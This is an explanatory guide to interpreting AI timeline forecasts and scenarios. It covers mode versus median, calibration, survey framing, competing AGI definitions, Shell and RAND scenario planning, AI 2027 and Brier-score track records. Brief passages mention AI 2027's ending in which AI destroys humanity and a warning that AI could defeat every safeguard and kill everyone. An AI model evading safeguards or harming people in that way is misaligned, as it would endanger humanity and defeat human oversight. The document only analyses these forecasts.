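# How far to trust AI timeline forecasts, and how to plan with AI scenarios

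## What AI timeline forecasts and scenarios are

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability, called the milestone. The milestone can be narrow, such as AI that writes software well enough for a company to do without human programmers. It can also be broad, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. An AI scenario is a story about how progress might unfold, including what the systems can do and when, who controls them, and how companies and governments react.

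Forecasting and scenario planning developed separately. Forecasters try to predict the future accurately. Scenario planning began in the military and the oil business, where its founders mainly wanted to stop generals and managers from assuming that the future would resemble the present. Since 2021 some writers on AI have combined the two, and readers can easily misunderstand what these writers are claiming.

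### Probabilities over dates

A careful forecaster does not name a single year. The forecaster spreads 100 percentage points of probability over the possible dates, including "never". Suppose someone gives these invented numbers for the arrival of AGI:

| Period | Probability | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030–34 | 25% | 70% |
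| Later or never | 30% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The 2030–34 row has a higher probability, but it covers five years, so each year gets only 5% if the probability is spread evenly. The forecaster could truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and that the odds are four to one against it. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The cumulative probability is 45% at the end of 2029 and rises by 5 points during 2030, so the median is the end of 2030. The forecast has no average date because it gives some probability to the event never happening.

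The mode comes before the median in most AI forecasts of this shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could take decades. The long tail of late dates makes the median later.

If 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the 20% for that year drops out and each remaining probability is divided by 0.8. The chance for 2028 rises from 15% to about 19%, and the median moves from the end of 2030 to the end of 2032. That two-year shift can look like a retreat, but it follows from the original numbers. Real forecasts also move for other reasons. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, charted the dates that several of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* gave for a superhuman coder, meaning AI that does any coding task of a top engineer faster and more cheaply. Their medians moved later during 2025, which the passing of time could partly explain. In early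 2026, two of the forecasters moved theirs earlier again, which the passing of time can't explain.

The gap between mode and median affects how to read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Seven months after publication, the team added a note, "to prevent misunderstandings", that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander (2025) had already explained this at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, reporting that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was working. They left the story at 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five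 chance of events moving that quickly or quicker.

### Calibration

A single outcome is very little evidence of whether a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, they have allowed for its arrival but consider it more likely not to happen, so either outcome is consistent with the forecast. People can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of all the events they gave a 20% chance will have happened.

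Judging a forecaster's calibration takes a long record of settled questions, and calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone plan for a particular day. Good forecasters also move their numbers away from the average when they have reason to.

Forecasts of AI milestones have a thin track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, the American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked and revised it). They found that too few forecasts have been settled to measure calibration on AGI. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a strong record on questions that have closed. But the strongest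 records come from short-term, well-specified questions, and skill at those may not carry over to an event without precedent. Sarma and colleagues also cite a tournament in which superforecasters (generalists with excellent records) and subject experts debated the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end. At least one group must be badly wrong, and we can't tell which from their credentials.

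### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters arrive at their dates in four main ways.

- **Surveys.** Researchers put the same questions to many experts. AI researchers who answered in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found in 2022.
- **Forecasting panels and markets.** Many people post probabilities or place bets, and the organisers pool them. On Metaculus the pooled median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.
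- **Extrapolated trends.** A forecaster fits a curve to something measurable and extends it. A favourite is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.
- **Models of inputs.** A forecaster projects what goes into AI, above all computing power, and estimates how much is needed for the milestone. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model took the computing capacity of the human brain as its yardstick and gave a median of around 2050.

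These dates cannot be compared directly because they refer to different milestones. Metaculus, for example, has to write criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think these narrower criteria probably make its dates earlier than those from surveys.

All of the methods still depend on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) extrapolated the time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. A leading company with this AI would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Between the turn of the year and April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly due to measurements showing that new models had continued a fast trend, and Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months instead of 5.5. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder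 from three years to one, after being impressed by a new model. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Forecasters also mix the methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described the same team's model, which used the time-horizon trend to estimate how much "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder requires. The update called this approach serviceable but weak, since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

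### Scenario forecasts and scenario sets

The word "scenario" is used for two different things. One is a scenario forecast, a single detailed storyline that its authors offer as their best guess. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy."

A scenario set is a group of contrasting storylines, usually without probabilities, that planners use to test a plan. For example, a health ministry might test its ten-year staffing plan against one scenario in which AI progress stalls and another in which AI outperforms most doctors within three years. The ministry can look for where the plan would fail without first deciding which scenario is likelier.

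People should therefore judge a scenario forecast differently from a set of scenarios. Events can count for or against a scenario forecast, allowing for how probable its authors thought it was. A set of scenarios can be useful even if none of them comes true, as long as it covered the dangers that mattered and helped somebody plan better.

*AI 2027* has two endings, but it is still not a set of scenarios. The second ending, a more hopeful branch added after the first was finished, starts from roughly the same premises. AI advances very fast in both, so a plan that works in both has not been tested against slow progress.

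### Kahn at RAND, Wack at Shell

Scenario planning began in the 1950s with work on nuclear war. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, came to think that military planning rested on wishful thinking. He wrote scenarios of an accidental nuclear war to make the point. The work was secret, and the public first learned of the method in 1960 from Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War*.

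Kahn (1967) defined a scenario in *The Use of Scenarios* as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Writing one forces analysts to work through details they would skip in an abstract discussion, and it supplies made-up case histories where real ones are scarce. Some critics found such stories dangerously remote from reality, and Kahn replied that a scenario is not a predictive device. Kahn also admitted that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they leave out, which is a good argument for writing more than one.

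Pierre Wack brought the method into business. In the late 1960s he worked for the French arm of the oil company Shell, whose planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) wrote that the French team's first attempt failed. The team combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, to produce four scenarios. These didn't help anyone make decisions because they only restated uncertainties that managers already knew about.

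Wack's team then looked for what he called "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can count on a flood some days later. In the oil market, demand for imports was climbing steeply, while the countries with the most oil had the least use for extra revenue and so had little reason to pump more.

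In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. The A family began with a disruption of oil supply in 1975. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow turn up, and the planners built it largely to show what a manager would have to believe to expect that. One B scenario, called "three miracles", required huge finds in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no crisis that required spare capacity.

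The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Shell's reputation for scenario planning rests largely on this episode, which calls for some caution because the main account is Wack's own. The scenarios also put the disruption about two years too late, and Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them in the months after the presentation. He concluded that a good document was worth little unless it changed how managers saw the world.

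Prediction has never really been the purpose of Shell's scenario planning (Harvard Business Review, 2013), but its scenarios did include a firm forecast. By 1973 Wack's planners were telling managers that a steep rise in oil prices was certain. They left open only when it would come, how large it would be and how everyone would respond.

### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

Kokotajlo (2021) approached scenarios through forecasting. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he tried to write the most realistic detailed history of the coming years that he could. He wrote the story of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. He "fully expect[ed] the actual world to diverge quickly" from the story. The exercise was still valuable, partly because he repeatedly had to ask what would really happen next and learned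 how little he knew.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The team again wrote period by period, then threw out the whole draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared the work to the US military's war games over Taiwan, an argument similar to Kahn's. Accuracy does matter for their other aim, which was to put concrete predictions on record so that people could see years later who had been right.

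By contrast, recent RAND advice from Sarma and colleagues urges governments to treat even numerical forecasts as material for scenarios. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This approach works for deciding what to prepare for, but less well for deciding how much to spend on each preparation, since a 2% chance and a 40% chance call for different budgets.

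In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Its study is called *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several plausible readings. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.

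Others read the same report and disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned against plans that need more time than this and plans that have no fallback if AI takes longer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepted that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but was much less sure that progress would then speed up until it reached superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that evidence about automating AI research does not show how soon AI will surpass top experts in every other field. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about the odds of the same event, while much of Tadepalli's objection concerns a different, later milestone.

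## Establishing what a forecast claims

Two people can give the same date for "AGI" and mean different events. Before judging a forecast, a reader should restate it in a sentence or two that answer four questions:

1. What exactly has to happen?
2. How likely does the forecaster think it is by the stated date?
3. What does the forecaster assume will or won't happen in the meantime?
4. How would anyone tell that it had happened?

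If the forecaster left a question unanswered, the restatement should mark it as "unstated", because readers who guess the answer end up judging a forecast the forecaster didn't make.

On 19 November 2026, the US government-technology site Nextgov published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The headline doesn't define superintelligence. "May" fits a probability of 3% as well as one of 80%, and "as soon as" marks the early end of a range whose middle could be decades away. A reader can conclude only that some experts think there is an unstated chance of superintelligence, in an unstated sense, in 2027. That might be a good reason to read the article, but it is too vague to plan around.

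Forecasters also write headlines that are firmer than their forecasts. Lifland and colleagues called their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they write "likely" instead of "will", and they forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, might or might not follow. They are forecasting that, if nobody deliberately slows AI development much, a company will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would rather keep than the best human ones.

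The fourth question is harder to answer for this forecast. No company is going to dismiss its researchers just to find out whether it needs them, so the milestone depends on a choice that nobody may ever make. People inside the company could make an informed guess, but everyone else will have to rely on indirect measures and on what the company chooses to publish.

### How wording moves the date

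The best evidence on how much definitions matter comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the results for two milestones that sound almost identical.

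AI Impacts called one of them high-level machine intelligence. It arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled answers were far apart:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
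|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

This is odd because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the researchers put it 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers.

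Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the gap. The order of the questions may have contributed, because AI Impacts asked the same people when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before asking about full automation. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may bring more obstacles to mind than thinking about "tasks" does. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported a gap in the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers gave medians of 45 years for every task and 122 years for every job.

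AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the time businesses take to adopt the technology should not explain the gap. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describes full automation as requiring adoption. Even careful reviewers can get a definition wrong, so it is worth looking up the original question.

The way a survey asks for probabilities also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which the chance of the milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years. People who are given fixed years tend to put the milestone later. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which many people took to mean that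 researchers had changed their minds. The shift is still meaningful because AI Impacts used nearly the same questions both times, but the year 2047 deserves less trust than the direction of change.

Analysts then have to combine the answers into one curve. For high-level machine intelligence, they fitted a smooth curve to the three points that each of 1,714 respondents had given, then averaged the curves to find the median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose half of the respondents were nearly sure that the milestone would come by 2035 and the other half that it would not come this century. The averaged curve would stay close to 50% for decades, and a handful of changed answers could move the median from the 2030s to the 2090s. The date of 2116 for full automation is especially fragile because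 respondents who were given fixed years gave no probabilities for dates that far off, so the result depends partly on the curve shape the analysts chose.

Critics have also objected that only about 15% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and that those with strong views about the future of AI may have been keener to answer. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. This makes bias from traits like career stage less likely, but the people who answered may still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

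The other objection, which Mowshowitz made in *AI Impacts Survey*, is that "every task" is a very high milestone. AI could transform the economy while still being worse than people at a few things, and a planner who waited for the last of them would be far too late. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set a lower bar by defining human-level machine intelligence as machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

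AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in the subtitle. By late 2026 the answers were about two years old, so they show what researchers believed before seeing any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

### What forecasters now mean by AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, used one of the most precise definitions of AGI available. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

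The median expert's date was 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. But the Institute had asked the question in two parts. It first asked how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive if it did arrive before 2100. The year 2050 answers only the second part, so the probabilities need multiplying by 0.8:

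| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but the claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" is probably seven or eight years too early.

The Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it has. Most AGI forecasts lack such a clear test. The drawback is that panellists are predicting one another's opinions, which could lag behind the technology or run ahead of it.

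Questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The Institute at first presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario, and corrected its report after readers objected. An expert could have answered 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose a different scenario.

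Company leaders tend to use shorter definitions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. He proposes testing this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

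Legg and Hassabis could both be right. Hardly anyone could have derived general relativity, so a system could easily meet Legg's definition and fail Hassabis's test. The test would also be hard to run fairly. Somebody would have to train a system only on the much smaller body of writing that existed in 1911, and if it failed, the cause might be the shortage of text.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
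|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI: better than 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, on sale, with a limit on cost | About 40% by 2050 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive things people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026; probability unstated |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
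| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain only some of the spread in these dates. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match the best people in each field, which takes more ability than the panel's AGI, so it would be expected to arrive later. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it about an even chance before 2028, while the panel's experts give the easier milestone about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's requirements on price and availability could account for a year or two of the gap. The panel also answered six months before METR published its report on Anthropic, and that report influenced the November forecasts more than anything else did. Most of the remaining gap is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues found that, across the field, people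 who work in the same organisations, look at the same data and use the same definitions still reach very different conclusions.

### Capability, deployment and social effect

A forecast can be about what AI can do, how widely people use it, or how society changes as a result. Sarma and colleagues call these stages capability, deployment and societal transformation. People often conflate them in public discussion.

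In September 2026 the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned in WIRED that AI's developers think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) objects to treating such warnings as dates. Someone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 needs separate arguments to show that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will kill everyone, all by that year.

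Davila Montenegro also warns against guessing a probability for each step and multiplying them, because the steps may be linked. For example, companies that rush to deploy dangerous AI probably also have weak safeguards. Someone who treats the two as independent will get a combined probability that is too low.

The best-known case for slow deployment is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, because both changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect adoption to be slow however fast the methods improve.

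Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from electric motors while they used them just to replace steam engines. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned the factory floor and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this limit comes from how fast organisations can change, which better technology does little to speed up.

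They expect even longer delays where mistakes are dangerous. US hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in development, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected what the doctor already suspected. In practice it missed about two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this give hospitals and regulators good reasons to move slowly.

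Narayanan and Kapoor also question the evidence that people are adopting AI unusually fast. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but many of them used it only occasionally. Generative AI use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in July 2025 in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He pointed out that many people use AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. Doctors were already asking chatbots about their patients, although no hospital had redesigned its wards around AI. His more important point was that a very fast takeoff doesn't require the wider economy to adopt AI. In *AI 2027*, the first big users of automated AI researchers are the companies that build them, which have strong incentives to adopt them quickly and don't need a regulator's approval first.

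This second reply seems right. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms is strong evidence against a forecast that AI will replace most office workers by 2028, but weak evidence against a forecast that one AI company will automate its own research by then. But Narayanan and Kapoor also have a separate argument against fast progress inside the companies. They think AI will need real-world experience to learn many important skills, and that collecting this experience takes time and is sometimes risky. If so, a company could automate much of its research and still have to wait for its systems to become good at medicine or diplomacy.

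The two camps later narrowed their disagreement. In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

Which of the three stages matters most depends on what a planner is deciding. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train most needs the date of deployment. A government worried about the theft of a powerful model needs the date of the capability, since a thief can steal an unreleased model.

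### Conditional forecasts

Many forecasts apply only under certain conditions. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a world war would not count against their answers. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but they also argue for such a slowdown and call for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If they bring about a slowdown and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, their forecast will not have been wrong, because its condition was not met.

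A planner usually wants the overall probability, which depends on how likely the condition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The milestone is likely if there is no slowdown but slightly less likely than not overall, even though both figures rest on the same view of the technology.

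Forecasters can also use conditions to split a hard question into easier ones. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. An answer of 20% would apply only if that condition were met. Someone who gave the condition a 25% chance would put the overall chance of such an acceleration at 5%, plus whatever chance they saw of it happening in some other way. Splitting the question also shows where forecasters differ. Two of them may agree about what automated research would lead to and disagree only about when it will arrive.

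Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more questions that are conditional on policy, because an official can't tell from a bare 20% chance of some event whether a particular decision would change it. Their advice is good, but the answers are easy to misuse. Forecasters might give a higher chance of an AI disaster in worlds where governments impose a pause than in worlds where they don't, even if they think a pause wouldn't raise the risk. Governments are more likely to impose a pause after something alarming has happened, and the alarming event is itself a sign of danger. To learn what a pause would achieve, someone has to ask how the risk would change if a government imposed one in otherwise identical circumstances.

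### A misreading from January 2026

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new version of its forecasting model, with later dates than it had given in the spring. In the following weeks several newspapers reported that the group had postponed the prediction it made in *AI 2027*. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. On 27 January the group responded with a post called *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

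Applying the four questions shows that the coverage confused AI abilities with one of their possible effects. The group had revised its dates for when AI would reach certain levels of ability, but the coverage was about the end of humanity. In *AI 2027*, AI destroys humanity in only one of the two endings, some years after 2027.

The reports also treated 2027 as a confident prediction, when it was only the mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, the single most likely year. His median was already 2028, so measuring the change from 2027 overstated it. The prediction also could not have been proven wrong by January 2026, when 2027 was still almost a year away.

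A fair but less dramatic restatement would have been that Kokotajlo now thought AI was as likely as not to automate coding at a leading company by late 2029, and still considered much earlier dates possible. The authors share some of the blame for the misreading, because they put a year in the title. But a reader who took the January reports as a retraction would have struggled to make sense of the group's later forecasts in 2026, which moved the dates earlier again.

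## Checking how earlier AI forecasts turned out

A forecaster's track record is the most direct evidence of how far to trust their next forecast. People mostly remember striking successes and failures, so it helps to collect every prediction each forecaster made and score them all the same way.

### The Brier score

The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave, as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

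The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, which comes from the event's unpredictability. The first term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so anyone who exaggerates or hedges should expect a worse score.

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer events that could be used to check their accuracy. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this by 2025 and the experts gave 8.6%.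 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Forecast | Brier score | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Experts, 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | 0.0074 |
| Anyone who said 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups did far worse than a coin-flipper on this question, though a single outcome proves little.

The two Brier scores are perhaps too close together, because both probabilities were near zero. The experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which could have justified much more preparation. Some analysts prefer the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The superforecasters scored 3.8 and the experts 2.5 (lower is better), and someone who had called the event impossible would have scored infinity.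 The logarithmic score is better for a planner who worries mainly about unlikely events.

### Predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

Most early predictions about AI didn't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997.

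*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. The most common answer, given by more than a third of the predictors, was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave much the same answers. Predictions that had already failed also looked just like those whose dates had not yet passed.

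Armstrong and Sotala showed that a date alone told the listener almost nothing, even when it came from an expert, because experts had been giving the same answer for decades regardless of the state of the technology. A forecast is worth more if the forecaster can say what evidence would have produced a different date. The study doesn't show that AGI is always 20 years away, though it is sometimes used to argue that. Somebody who gave the usual answer in 2012 was predicting AGI between 2027 and 2037, and might turn out to be right.

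### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

People can check forecasts of test scores within a year or two. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was about 13%, and the result was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from law to physics, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%.

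Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results had been in the far tail of what the forecasters thought possible. He and the experts he had talked to had also expected slower progress. But the forecasters slightly overestimated progress in making image-recognition systems resist deliberately misleading pictures.

After the surprise of 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. His forecasts and those on Metaculus did well, while the 2023 forecasts from the forecasters commissioned in 2021 were again too low. Steinhardt and the Metaculus users were forecasting only one year ahead instead of two, and they had also seen the earlier miss and adjusted to it.

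### The tournament's other questions

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, each group had given a low probability to what happened:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
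| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The tournament's climate results suggest that experts don't always forecast their own field better than generalists do. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, and the real amount was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. Over all the settled questions, the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical.

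Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the extended trend either. When an expert forecasts a measurable quantity, it therefore makes sense to draw the trend line first and ask why the expert departs from it.

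### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written jointly with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compared their answers with the results. Most of the respondents already expected fast progress, and half thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. The respondents underestimated progress in cybersecurity and slightly overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software.

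They did much worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales scaled up to a year) of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which may have contributed to the error. But Epoch AI calculated that even with the right starting figure, and growth at the top of the range that many of them had used, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

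The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, began in the summer of 2025, and most of its questions are about 2027 or later. So far, its members seem to have underestimated how fast AI would progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

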